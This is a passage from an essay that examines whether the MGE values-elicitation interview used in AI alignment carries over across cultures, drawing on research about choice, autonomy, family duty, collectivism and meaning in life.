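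Savani and colleagues explain the difference with two "models of agency", or shared ideas about how a good person acts. Under the disjoint model, which they consider typical of middle-class North America, good actions express one's own preferences and goals. Under the conjoint model, which they attribute to India, good actions respond to the expectations of others, which may mean restraining one's preferences. This is a plausible reading, but no relatives had a stake in the choice of pen, and the experiments don't show what the Indian students were responding to instead. Preferences also guided most choices in Mumbai, since picking at random among five pens would yield the favourite only about 20% of the time. Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday consumer choices by people like these students.

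For AI alignment, the results are stronger evidence against relying on preferences than against MGE. A developer who inferred what users like from what they pick would be wrong more often with Indian users than with American users. MGE instead elicits what a person was attending to, which is what a developer needs to know about someone who passes over a favourite pen. MGE would have trouble, though, if the person didn't think of the episode as a choice.

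Responses to choice also differ by class within the United States. Savani and colleagues cite a study by Snibbe and Markus (2005) in which working-class European Americans, unlike middle-class ones, liked pens they had chosen no better than pens an experimenter gave them. Markus and Schwartz (2010), in *Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?*, conclude that educated, affluent Westerners can't assume that everyone shares their understanding of choice. Klingefjord and colleagues, who did not match their American sample to the population by class, could have looked for such a difference within the United States.

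### What counts as a choice

Savani studied what people see as a choice in a doctoral thesis, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), and, with Markus and others, in the paper *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010). According to the thesis, Americans reported making more choices in a day than Indians did. They were also more likely to describe their actions as choices after an experimenter had subtly led everyone through the same series of acts. The Americans also counted more choices when both groups watched a video of an actor spending time in his apartment.

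The more important a real-life decision was, the more likely Americans were to call it a choice and the less likely Indians were to do so. This bears directly on MGE because MGE's questions are about meaningful choices, which will often be important ones. If the result holds, "choice" is a worse label for Indian participants' decisions the more important those decisions are.

It is uncertain how much of this holds. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat parts of the 2010 paper with new participants. Safin and colleagues repeated the video experiment in 2019 and obtained nearly the same averages as the original. Indians clicked less often than Americans when asked to mark the actor's choices, but not in a control task ($F(1,444) = 19.51$, $p \approx 0.00001$), so they weren't just slower to click. The atlas records a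 student replication from Boyce and colleagues' 2023 collection as a failure.

The third attempt concerned actions that involve other people. In the original study, 128 Indians described 71% of their actions towards others as choices, but only 61% of their purely personal actions. The 90 Americans described 82% and 83% as choices, respectively. Klein and colleagues repeated the study in 2018 as part of a project that retested 28 psychological findings in many countries. They found no difference among their 122 Indian students, who described 63% of both kinds of action as choices. Across all 3,506 university participants, the figures were 82% for actions towards others and 74% for personal ones. The Indian students were therefore still less likely than the sample as a whole to describe their actions as choices, although Klein and colleagues didn't set out to test that.

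Other researchers got mixed results even when they reanalysed the original data. FORRT lists one reanalysis from 2020 that was mostly successful and another from 2022 that reproduced only two of the five claims it checked. The finding that Indians notice fewer choices in the same stream of behaviour is reasonably well supported. The atlas lists no successful replication of the finding about importance, which matters most for MGE, so an interviewer should treat that finding as a reason to run a pilot rather than as an established fact about India.

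Asking people about choices may also change their answers. According to *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice*, a 2019 review, making choices gives people a "choice mind-set" that leads them to see choices even where they have only one option. In Savani's thesis, Americans who had been led to see another person's actions as choices became more willing to blame victims for bad outcomes and more opposed to policies that limit individual liberty for the benefit of society.

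Savani, Stephens and Markus (2017), in *Choice as an engine of analytic thought*, found that people who recalled choices, rather than actions, afterwards paid more visual attention to the main objects in a scene. People who thought of others' behaviour as choices were also more likely to group objects by category than by how they relate to one another. Looking at a picture is very different from attending to a sick parent, but it would be worth knowing whether the word "choice" in an MGE interview makes relationships less likely to appear on the card.

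### The case for endorsement

The main reply to this research comes from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. They hold that all people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, and do badly if they lack any one of them. Autonomy here means acting willingly and endorsing what one does. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) distinguish it from independence, which means not relying on others. Someone can therefore depend on others willingly or unwillingly, and can be self-reliant because they believe in it or because nobody will help.

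Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003), in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, tested this on 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. They asked about individualist practices and collectivist ones, and divided each into horizontal practices, which treat people as equals, and vertical ones, which involve rank, competition or sacrifice to the group. For every practice, participants rated how far each of several reasons explained why they did it or would do it. Four of the reasons run from pressure to endorsement:

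- someone insists on it, or there is a reward or punishment (external);
- other people would approve, and one would feel guilty or ashamed otherwise (introjected);
- one personally believes it is important (identified);
- one has considered the alternatives and fully chosen it (integrated).

Each rating runs from 1 to 5. Researchers combine them into an index of relative autonomy, usually with these weights:

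$$RAI = -2\,(\text{external}) - (\text{introjected}) + (\text{identified}) + 2\,(\text{integrated})$$

The index runs from −12 to 12, and a positive score means that endorsement outweighs pressure. Chirkov (2008), in *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism*, adds students from Brazil and Canada, for a total of 828, and gives these averages:

| Country | Horizontal individualism | Horizontal collectivism | Vertical individualism | Vertical collectivism |
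|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6.11 | 6.05 | 3.56 | 5.12 |
| Canada | 3.86 | 4.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |

In the table, Korean students endorsed practices such as cultivating a personal identity more than American students did, and Turkish students endorsed keeping harmony in a group about as much as relying on themselves. A simple division of countries into individualist and collectivist would not predict these results. In every sample, people who endorsed their practices more also reported higher well-being, whatever the kind of practice.

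Other studies had similar results. Sheldon and colleagues (2004), whose work Chirkov summarises, asked students in China, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States to list their own goals and then rate their reasons for pursuing them. This method is closer to MGE because the participants supplied the content. In all four places, self-endorsed reasons outweighed pressure and predicted well-being. In Pakistan, where parents strongly emphasise obedience, Stewart and colleagues (2000) found that support for autonomy at home mattered to both boys and girls. They also thought this support helped children adopt their parents' values, including "acceptance of others' will". Such acceptance is compatible with autonomy if autonomy means endorsement rather than independence.

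### Problems with the measure

Critics such as the psychologist Joan Miller object that people in some cultures find duty satisfying in itself, a claim the next section examines. The objection matters for the questionnaire, which Chirkov prints in full, because its second reason combines "I think I should do it" with guilt, shame and anxiety. Someone who feels a firm "should" without any anxiety cannot record that separately.

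The effect on the score can be large. Suppose two daughters look after their mother. Both rate outside pressure 1, personal importance 5 and having fully chosen the care 4. The first rates approval and guilt 1 and scores 10. The second believes in the care just as strongly but also thinks she should provide it and would be ashamed not to, so she rates approval and guilt 5. She scores 6 because the index counts her sense of obligation against her autonomy.

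The fourth reason has a different fault, which is that it brings options back into a measure meant to assess endorsement. To rate it highly, people must have "fully considered alternatives" and feel free in choosing. A man who has never considered leaving his elderly mother alone can't honestly say he weighed the alternatives, though he may endorse caring for her more firmly than someone who did.

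The wording of the items may also partly explain the low scores for vertical collectivism. The vertical items include doing what pleases one's family "even if one detests that activity" and giving up a hobby because the family disapproves, while the horizontal items include helping a relative with money and sharing tools with neighbours. Anyone would find it harder to endorse an act described as detestable. A vertical item about asking for a grandfather's blessing before a journey might have scored differently.

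Chirkov reports that the scales passed tests of measurement equivalence, the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each population. These tests compare how answers to the items correlate in each population, so they can't detect a reason that the questionnaire omits in all of them.

The samples were students, and the link with well-being is a correlation between two self-reports. Happier people may simply take a kinder view of why they do things. In *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, a 2026 restatement of the theory, Bradshaw and Ryan argue that a few self-report items are often effective but concede that they can't capture all of autonomy. Behaviour doesn't always match the questionnaire results. In an online experiment published in 2018, instructions meant to support autonomy made American professionals more motivated and Indian professionals less so. Perhaps the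 instructions gave the Indian professionals options they didn't want, without changing how far they endorsed what they were doing, but anyone defending the theory's prediction of universal benefits needs evidence for that explanation.

MGE does not depend on the claim about universal benefits. It requires only that people in many countries can distinguish what they stand behind from what they do under pressure, and can say which is which. There is good evidence for this weaker claim.

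### What an interviewer can ask about

The chatbot might ask a man in Kano about an important choice, and he might mention paying his younger brother's school fees. If it then asks what he was attending to in making that choice, he might answer that their father had died and he was the eldest. He has described what the situation required. If the chatbot presses him on how he decided, he may politely invent a deliberation, and the values card will record it. If it moves on to look for a "real" choice, it may find one that matters much less to him.

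A question about what he stands behind doesn't require alternatives. He can say that he is glad to have paid, that he would think less of himself otherwise, and that he kept an eye on whether his brother felt like a burden. The last answer is an attentional policy, which he could supply without agreeing that he chose anything. The research on endorsement gives some reason to expect such a question to work better across cultures, though it has mostly used rating scales with ready-made reasons. An open question in Hausa would need its own trial, along with the other changes to the interview.

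India and South Korea cannot represent Nigeria or the United Arab Emirates. Kitayama and Salvador (2023), in *Cultural Psychology*, argue that most cultures fall between the individualist West and the collectivist East described in textbooks, and that interdependence takes different forms. They associate Arab societies with honour and South Asia with argument. They also warn that the same behaviour can serve independence in one place and interdependence in another. For example, a participant in Abu Dhabi might describe a decision in forceful, first-person terms because the family's honour was at stake, and an interviewer could mistake this for individualism.

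People also endorse things that are not values in MGE's sense, such as brushing their teeth, so the chatbot would still have to check whether a policy is constitutive or merely useful.

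## Duty to family and group as something people value

People who do what their family expects may be giving in to pressure or doing what matters most to them. Under Edelman's checklist for values cards, other people's expectations are grounds for rejecting a candidate value. That rule makes sense only if people tend to care less about something once others expect it of them. The psychologist Joan Miller has long argued that this is true of Americans but not of Indians.

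### Helping because others expect it

Miller, Das and Chakravarthy (2011), in *Culture and the Role of Choice in Agency*, asked Americans and Indians about situations in which a person helps relatives or friends, and varied how strongly others expected the help. Americans associated helping with less choice and satisfaction when the expectation was strong, but the strength of the expectation made little difference to Indians' answers. A stronger sense of duty went with more satisfaction and a greater sense of choice among the Indians, but not among the Americans.

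In 1990, Miller, Bersoff and Harwood asked Indians and Americans about people who failed to help their child, a best friend or a stranger. Indians generally saw a moral failing even when the need was small. Americans saw one when a life was at stake or when parents neglected a fairly serious need of their child's, but otherwise they tended to think that helping was up to the person. According to *A Cultural Psychology of Agency*, a later review of this research programme, Americans tend to treat helping as a personal choice and Indians as a duty that comes with a role.

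These results are consistent with self-determination theory, because an Indian woman who feels that she chose to do what her uncle expected is autonomous in the theory's sense. They are also consistent with MGE, whose published definition doesn't mention expectations. But an interviewer who follows the checklist would make mistakes more often in India than in the United States, because others' expectations are a poor guide to how an Indian helper feels about helping.

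The evidence is limited because helping a friend in a questionnaire demands less than nursing a parent for six years. Satisfaction is also a weaker condition than MGE's, since people can be satisfied to have filed their taxes without thinking that doing so is part of living well.

Some philosophers share what Miller found to be the American view. In "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories" (1976), Michael Stocker imagines a hospital patient who is touched by a visit from his friend Smith until Smith explains that he came out of duty. Most readers feel that something is missing, which suggests that we value the affection and could do without the duty. Miller's results give reason to doubt that everyone would react this way, at least if the visitor were a son rather than a friend. The intuition isn't universal in the West either. Kant thought that an act has moral worth only if it is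 done from duty, so his view would also conflict with Edelman's checklist.

*Psychometric properties of the Chinese Responsibility Scale in university students* (Shek, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a Confucian account of why duty and affection needn't compete. Westerners today often separate strict duties from good deeds that nobody can demand, while Confucians, on this account, blend responsibility with good will and see both as part of being someone's child or parent. Shek and colleagues built a questionnaire on this idea, with items on both duty and willingness. In Hong Kong, 963 students rated its statements from 1 to 6. The average was 4.83 for the statement that taking on family responsibilities is very important, 4.80 for being willing to take them on, and 4.92 for being willing to care for elderly parents.

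The lowest of the 20 averages, 4.22, was for often helping with household chores, so some of this willingness is probably easier to express than to act on. Student helpers recruited whoever they could, and the study had no comparison group from another culture. During drafting, experts who reviewed the items objected that pleasing others did not seem relevant to responsibility, and the team revised the draft. These experts, at least, distinguished owing something to one's family from wanting its approval, whereas the standard questionnaire on autonomy combines the two.

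### How psychologists measured collectivism

India and Hong Kong are only two places, so a measure that covers most of the world would help estimate how often this kind of duty would come up in MGE elsewhere. The obvious candidate is the scale from individualism to collectivism, but researchers have used those words to mean several different things.

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede introduced the best-known country scores for individualism in 1980. He based them on surveys from around 1970 that asked IBM employees how important various features of a job were. Employees in individualist countries cared more about freedom and challenge, while those in collectivist countries cared more about training and good physical working conditions. The item most typical of individualism was a job that leaves enough time for one's "personal or family life", so employees who wanted time to look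 after a parent would have pushed their country's score towards individualism.

Researchers and intercultural trainers were still using Hofstede's scores decades after he produced them. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that The Culture Factor, the consultancy associated with his framework, replaced the scores in 2023. The original data were old and unrepresentative, and critics doubted that the questions measured what they were supposed to.

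In 1991, Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama applied the contrast to how people understand themselves rather than to countries. In their theory, people with an independent self understand themselves through their own traits and wishes, while people with an interdependent self understand themselves through their relationships. They associated the independent self with North America and western Europe, and the interdependent self with Japan and much of the rest of the world. The theory was very influential, but questionnaires based on it often failed to show the differences it predicted.

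In 2016, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues, in *Beyond the 'East-West' Dichotomy*, argued that there are several ways of being independent and that they don't go together. They developed a model with seven dimensions from a survey of 2,924 students in 16 countries, then tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. Each dimension concerns a different part of life:

| Part of life | Independent answer | Interdependent answer |
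|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Difference from others | Similarity to others |
| Experiencing oneself | Self-containment | Connection to others |
| Making decisions | Self-direction | Openness to influence |
| Looking after oneself | Self-reliance | Dependence on others |
| Moving between situations | Consistency | Variability |
| Communicating | Self-expression | Harmony |
| Facing conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others |

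Every cultural group combined independence in some parts of life with interdependence in others. The mix varied with a country's wealth, religious heritage and individualism, and did not follow a line from West to East. Latin Americans have repeatedly described themselves in quite independent terms, although textbooks usually call them collectivists.

In the model's terms, the MGE interview favours self-expression, because participants have to talk about what moved them, and self-direction, because they have to explain how they decided. It doesn't require them to put their own interests first. A woman who overrules her father's protests and comes home to nurse him is self-directed and committed to another person, and she could do very well in the interview. A man who is just as committed, but nurses his father because the family met and decided that he should, would have less to tell the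 chatbot.

*Individualism–collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt country scores for individualism from nationally representative surveys in 102 countries and territories. It found that Hofstede's scores considerably overstate how individualist English-speaking countries are and how collectivist East Asia is. The new index combines freedom rather than conformity, tolerance of people who are different, and equality rather than discrimination. Societies that scored as more individualist on it were not more selfish.

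The new index is a better measure than Hofstede's of how free and tolerant a society is, but a poor measure of what adults think they owe their parents. A country could become much more tolerant of minorities while people's sense of duty to their parents stayed the same. For the purposes of MGE, then, calling a country collectivist is not very informative unless the kind of collectivism is specified.

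### Duty without warmth

When Thomas Talhelm, now a psychologist at Arizona State University, was a research assistant in Michigan, leading cultural psychologists told him not to bother with collectivism scales because they "don't work". Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, describe some of the results behind that advice. One study found no difference in how much people in China and the United States said they valued independence, and the next found that the Chinese valued it more. A review of 76 studies found no reliable difference in collectivism between East Asia and the West. Dolan (2026), in *Massive study upends our understanding of the psychology of collectivism*, reports that the scales did no better than chance at detecting the expected difference, and that one meta-analysis found Japan less collectivist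 than the United States.

Psychologists already had two explanations. People in some cultures agree more readily with survey statements, even contradictory ones. People also tend to compare themselves with their neighbours, so an American who is devoted to her family by American standards may give herself a high score. In a September 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is evidence for both effects but argue that the main fault lay in the concept.

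They argue that the older scales mixed two attitudes. The first, which they call "warm fuzzy" collectivism, is a friendly feeling towards people in general. Rutar (2026), in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists*, lists its elements from the paper: warm emotions about other people, a readiness to express them and identify with others, a dislike of competition and self-interest, and little distinction between close and distant relationships. The second, "responsibilism", is the belief that one has binding duties to particular people, such as parents and close friends. It doesn't require warm feelings or extend to strangers.

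Rutar reports that Americans put relationships ahead of personal success more than Chinese people do. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with "Winning is everything" averaged 3.5 in China and 2.3 in the United States, though most of the cultural psychologists consulted had expected Americans to agree more. The experts were also wrong about "My relationships with others are more important than my own accomplishments", which averaged 4.6 in the United States and 3.7 in China.

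People can feel a strong duty to others without feeling much warmth toward them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Your Understanding of Collectivism Is Probably Wrong*, Talhelm cites research from Ghana, where people were much more likely than Americans to suspect their friends of secretly plotting against them. If friendship can involve such suspicion, a person's sense of what they owe a friend can't rest entirely on enjoying the friend's company.

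ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, a press release about the paper, gives the main results. Talhelm tested a scale of concrete duties on 12,247 people in 100 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. One belief that it counts as responsibilism is that families should care for ageing parents at home. Africa and South Asia scored highest, followed by East, Southeast and Central Asia. North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The new scale overlapped little with eight of the most cited older ones, and it predicted several things better than they did:

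- how far people give blood to relatives rather than strangers;
- how many people live alone;
- how far people expect one another to lie for a friend in court.

Rutar adds that people in high-duty cultures return fewer lost wallets to strangers, and that the scores are consistent with the Global Collectivism Index, which other researchers built from behaviour instead of attitudes.

Little criticism has been published so far. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, accepts that researchers may have mischaracterised collectivism but finds the paper's terminology loaded and possibly misleading. Downes has a point about the names, since "warm fuzzy" sounds silly and "responsibilism" sounds grown-up, but they don't affect anyone's score.

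A more serious worry is circularity. Talhelm and colleagues fault the older scales for missing a difference between East and West that experts expected, but they also show that experts expect the wrong things, so finding the expected difference doesn't in itself make a scale better. Evidence from behaviour could show that it is better without relying on experts' expectations, though some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. People who think parents should live with their children unsurprisingly live alone less often, and living alone also takes money. Blood donation is less closely related to the content of the scale, but hospitals in many poorer countries ask relatives to replace the blood a patient uses, so the figures may partly reflect how hospitals work.

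With those reservations, the separation of duty from warmth looks sound, and it clarifies the problem for MGE. Nigeria and China, two of the three countries where Klingefjord and colleagues were unsure about their method, are in regions where people score well above Americans on duty. Edelman explicitly excludes visions of what a family should be like, and the belief that families should care for ageing parents at home is one. MGE would therefore exclude the statements on which these countries differ most from the United States.

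We can't tell from the scores whether MGE would be wrong to do so. Two people could both strongly agree that children should take in their parents, even if one cherishes the duty and the other dreads it. They would get the same score, and we could tell them apart only by interviewing them.

The filter also has some merit. People who feel bound to lie for a friend in court may consider this part of being a good friend, and a developer is unlikely to want a model to learn it from them. But a card about loyalty or closeness wouldn't solve the problem, because the same person could lie in court out of loyalty. An interviewer who had recorded the duty would at least know that it conflicts with the duty to tell the court the truth, and could ask about that conflict.

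### The daughter who had to

Suppose that a nurse from Kerala, in southern India, gives up a job in Manchester to look after her father, who has had a stroke. When the chatbot asks her about the decision, she says, "I had to." She might mean any of several things:

- Her father had nobody else and could not pay for care.
- Her relatives would never have let her forget it if she had stayed away.
- She owed it to him.
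- She could not have brought herself to do anything else.

MGE is right not to record the first two as values. Edelman would call lack of money a tough situation, and fear of the relatives is pressure. The fourth is what Harry Frankfurt called volitional necessity. His example was Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Luther meant that he cared too much to act differently, and a card could record what he cared about without losing anything important.

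The third meaning is the difficult one. If the chatbot treats "I had to" as a rule, its instructions tell it to ask what good thing the rule makes possible. The nurse thinks about it and says that her father is less frightened at night, and that the two of them talk as they haven't talked in years. If the chatbot instead asks what she owed him and what she watches for in trying to give it, she describes something else. The two conversations could produce these cards:

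| | After asking what good the rule serves | After asking about the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Unhurried Closeness | Caring for the One Who Raised Me |
| Summary | Being near my father while there is still time | Giving my father the care that a child owes a parent |
| What she attends to | Moments when he relaxes because I am in the room; stories he has never told me; chances to be tender with him | Needs he should be able to bring to his own child; signs that he feels like a burden; promises I have made him; whether my brother and I are each doing our part |

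She would probably approve either card, since everything on both is true of her. So the high satisfaction ratings in the American trial wouldn't show that the first card had left something out.

The difference appears when her circumstances change. Suppose her father develops dementia, stops recognising her and shouts when she comes in. Most of what she would look for under the first card is gone, so it gives her little reason to stay, while the second card still applies. Now suppose his mind is clear and he tells her to go back to Manchester because he wants her to have her career. He may have released her from the obligation, as people often can when something is owed to them. He can't release her from closeness in the same way, so the first card gives her as much reason to stay as before. A model that used the first card to advise her could be wrong in both cases.

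Edelman has a reply, which is that an obligation isn't something people attend to. It explains why the nurse attends to her father, and a values card is only meant to record what she attends to. But the obligation also affects where she looks. Without it she would have no reason to keep track of her promises or of her brother's share of the work. The second card fits the published definition as it stands, because every line on it names something to attend to and she regards attending to it as part of living well. (Whether the format should also have a place for the obligation itself is a matter for the section on changing the interview.)

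Often the translation does no harm. The nurse may also have had a rule of phoning home every Sunday. If the chatbot asks what the rule was for and she says it kept them in touch, it should record staying in touch as the value. Once she lives at home, the rule has no point, and she will drop it without regret. Edelman's theory that norms have something meaningful behind them describes rules like this one well.

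An interviewer can tell the two kinds of rule apart by asking whether the person would still have the duty if the good thing were gone or came about in some other way. For example, she might be asked, "If he hadn't known who you were, would you still have had to come?" If she says no, the duty served the closeness, and the first card is accurate. If she says yes, the closeness was a welcome side effect, and the first card wrongly presents it as her reason. The question is similar to Edelman's own test of taking a person's reasons away.

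Edelman's other tests conflict in her case. She wouldn't send a clone to sit with her father, which makes the policy constitutive. But she may have only one reason for thinking it wise, that he is her father, while Edelman expects a constitutive policy to have many scattered reasons. She also checks whether her care is working, because he has to eat and take his pills. By Edelman's standard, such checking is a sign of an instrumental policy, but nobody can carry out a duty of care without it. The tests may agree as often as Edelman says among people who talk mainly about honesty and friendship, but a trial in Kerala would need to check this again.

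If interviewers always ask what good a duty serves, they will record warmth where people meant duty, the same mistake Talhelm and colleagues found in the older scales. Cards from Kerala and Ohio would then look much alike, and researchers might conclude that people everywhere value closeness to their parents. That would be true, but it would reveal as little about how the two places differ as those 76 studies did.

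The second card also shows a disagreement that the first one doesn't. The interviewer could ask the nurse whether her brother had to come home too. She might say yes, or she might say that sons send money and daughters come back. If she gives the second answer, the duty she values depends on a division of labour that other women in Kerala reject, including some who will take part in the same trial.

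## What people in different countries call meaningful

MGE's inventors describe values as sources of meaning and expect people to recognise meaning when they come across it. Edelman said on the podcast of RadicalxChange, a foundation interested in technology and democracy, that people can say which of the previous week's experiences were most and least meaningful, and that "there's nobody really who struggles with those questions".

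A nurse from Kerala who spent last week turning her father in bed, arguing with a pharmacy and sitting up with him at night might struggle to say what was meaningful about it. She could call the nights necessary, or right, without thinking to call them meaningful. She could still think that a daughter who didn't watch over him would be living badly.

Edelman began working on meaning at Couchsurfing, a website where travellers find strangers to stay with for free. Edelman's team there used a machine-learning model to classify guests' reviews by how meaningful the stay had been. Guests who write these reviews have had practice with questions about meaning, so they are a poor guide to how other people would handle such questions.

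### Meaningful lives and meaningful moments

Psychologists who study "meaning in life" mostly ask about a life as a whole. They now usually divide meaning into three parts, which are described in *Attachment to God and meaning in life*, a study of ultra-Orthodox and secular people. A life has coherence if it makes sense to the person living it, purpose if meaningful goals guide it, and mattering if it has significance in the wider world. A person can have one of these without another. A retired widower whose life makes sense to him may have no goals left, and a young campaigner may have a clear purpose but suspect that nothing she does will make any difference.

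MGE uses a narrower sense of meaning. In the 2021 draft, Edelman describes values as things that "feel right and meaningful when you do them", such as being creative or vulnerable. An activity can be meaningful in this sense even if the person's life as a whole lacks coherence, purpose or mattering. The widower could find it meaningful to prune his roses with his full attention.

National scores for meaning in life therefore wouldn't show whether people have values in MGE's sense. The international research is still useful because it gives some idea of how people understand the question.

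### What people name

Silver, van Kessel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For their report, *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, they asked people which aspects of life they currently found "meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying". People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers by topic.

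Family was the most common topic in 14 of the 17 economies. The exceptions were Spain, where health came first with 48%, Taiwan, where society and its institutions did, and South Korea, where material well-being did. Mentions of work ranged from 43% in Italy to 6% in South Korea. In the United States 15% mentioned religion, and nowhere else did more than 5%. These are the figures for six of the economies:

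| | Family | Friends and community | Society and institutions | Named only one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 56% | 28% | 19% | 23% |
| United States | 49% | 20% | 14% | 24% |
| Spain | 36% | 13% | 20% | 24% |
| Japan | 26% | 8% | 4% | 59% |
| South Korea | 16% | 3% | 8% | 62% |
| Taiwan | 15% | 6% | 38% | 46% |

The share of people who mentioned family was three and a half times as high in Australia as in South Korea, but this does not mean that Australians care that much more about their families. Most South Koreans named only one topic, which lowers the percentage for every topic there. Material well-being ranked first in South Korea with 19%, but second in Spain with 42%. Silver and colleagues therefore report each topic's rank as well as its percentage.

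Family ranks only third in South Korea and Taiwan, although East Asians score higher than Americans on Talhelm's scale of duty. This may be partly because the question was about satisfaction. Someone who looks after a parent because she has to could easily leave him off a list of things she finds satisfying. One woman in Taiwan praised the island's convenience stores and public health insurance, which probably satisfy her but aren't things she wants to honour or cherish.

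This variation is compatible with MGE's definition, so MGE interviews would be working as intended if they turned up health in Spain and faith in the United States.

The topics are also much broader than values. One New Zealander wouldn't mind anything else changing as long as family was around, while an Australian woman wanted to instil a sense of respect in her children. Both answers are about family, but they would lead to different values cards. Under material well-being, people mentioned having no debt and earning enough to support a family. If a man mentioned supporting a family, a chatbot would have to find out whether he sees his income purely as a means or sees providing for his children as part of being a good father.

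Pew surveyed only advanced economies, so its results can't show what people would name in Nigeria or China.

### Silence, short answers and searching

A participant who doesn't understand the question poses a more serious problem than one who gives an unexpected answer. In the Pew survey, the share of people who didn't understand the question, didn't know how to answer or didn't want to ranged from 1% in Spain to 23% in the United States. Since the United States had the highest share, a lack of answers doesn't necessarily show that the idea of a meaningful life is unfamiliar to people.

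In its appendix on methods, Pew Research Center says it thinks more Americans may have skipped the question because of how they were surveyed. Americans typed their answers online, at the end of a questionnaire and with no interviewer present, while respondents in other countries spoke to someone on the phone.

The length of an answer is no better a guide to culture. On the phone, Britons used eight words on average, while Australians and New Zealanders used 18. Richer and better-educated people were often more likely to answer and gave more detail. MGE's chatbot also requires people to type, so in any country it may get its fullest answers from people used to writing about themselves.

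Research on searching for meaning provides better evidence about how people relate to the question. The psychologist Michael Steger's Meaning in Life Questionnaire has one set of statements about having meaning, such as "I understand my life's meaning", and another about looking for it, such as "I am looking for something that makes my life feel meaningful". In 2008, Steger and colleagues published results from about a thousand young adults in the United States and a similar number in Japan.

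Shekriladze, Javakhishvili and Chkhaidze (2021), in *Culture Related Factors May Shape Coping During Pandemics*, report that the Americans said they had more meaning than the Japanese, who said they searched for it more. Americans who searched more tended to have less meaning, while Japanese who searched more tended to have more. Americans seem to search for meaning because they lack it, whereas in Japan searching may be part of having a meaningful life.

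Later studies partly support this contrast. Fung and Fung (2020), in *Presence of Meaning Mediates the Relationship Between Meaning Search and Outcome*, surveyed 2,014 adults aged 18 to 96. People who searched more for meaning tended to have more of it in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but less of it in Germany, the United States and the Czech Republic, though this tendency was weaker among older people. *How Does Search for Meaning Lead to Presence of Meaning*, a study of Korean soldiers, mentions similar results from Korea.

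Ching (2015), in *Testing a Dialectical Model of Meaning in Life in Four Cultures*, compared 153 people in the United States, 122 in Australia, 223 in China and 191 in Japan. The evidence that searching for meaning relates differently to having it across cultures was less definitive, and some findings held up best when comparing only the United States and Japan. Shekriladze and colleagues cite a study of Eastern European adolescents that found a strong positive correlation between searching for meaning and having it, so the relationship doesn't divide neatly between East and West.

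The questionnaire itself may exaggerate the contrast. A tendency to agree with statements, which also affected the collectivism scales, could raise people's scores on both having meaning and searching for it. That would increase the correlation in Japan even if the Japanese understood meaning exactly as Americans do. Shimai, Arimitsu and Steger (2019), in *Meaning in life across developmental stages among Japanese adults*, found that the questionnaire's two parts remained distinct among 2,000 Japanese adults, but a tendency to agree can still raise scores on both.

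Self-flattery could also affect how much meaning people report. Heintzelman, Mohideen and colleagues (2020) asked 406 people about meaning in life, and the respondents rated their own lives as more meaningful than the average person's. If Japanese students are more modest, they will report less meaning even if they don't have less.

If the contrast is real all the same, it would suit MGE better than one might expect. Edelman counts a sense of more to discover as a sign of a constitutive policy, so a person can have a value and still be searching, as people in Japan seem to. An American who hears a question about meaning as a test of whether she has found hers yet may be a more difficult participant than a Japanese person who is still searching.

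### Wealth and religion

In 2014, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used data from the Gallup World Poll, which had asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries said yes more often than people in rich ones, partly because they were more religious. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis, reports a correlation of −0.33 between countries' average sense of meaning and their average life satisfaction. This link is modest, accounting for only about a tenth of the variation between countries.

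The Global Flourishing Study, which follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, including Nigeria, found a similar pattern. In its first results, published in 2025, richer countries tended to do better on financial security and worse on meaning. The study measures meaning by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how worthwhile they feel the things they do are and how well they understand their purpose in life. Only the first rating is close to what MGE is meant to capture. A country could score well on the combined measure because its people find their daily activities worthwhile or because they believe that God has a purpose for them.

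Gallup's question is ambiguous in the same way. A devout woman can infer that her life has a purpose because she believes God made her, whatever she does with it, while a woman with no religion has to judge by the life itself and may conclude that it has none.

*Meaning Reflectivity in Later Life* describes a multinational study that fits this explanation. Thinking more about the meaning of life was linked to higher life satisfaction among people who often attended religious services and to lower satisfaction among those who rarely did. The link was also more negative in more globalised countries.

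This kind of variation could lead researchers using MGE to mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in values. A woman in Kano might reserve the word "meaningful" for what God has given her to do. If the interview relied on that word, her cards would leave out the care she takes over cooking for guests, even though she would never send a clone to do it. A woman in Stockholm who cooks for guests with the same care might call it the most meaningful thing she does all week, and her cards would include it.

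### Ikigai and other translations

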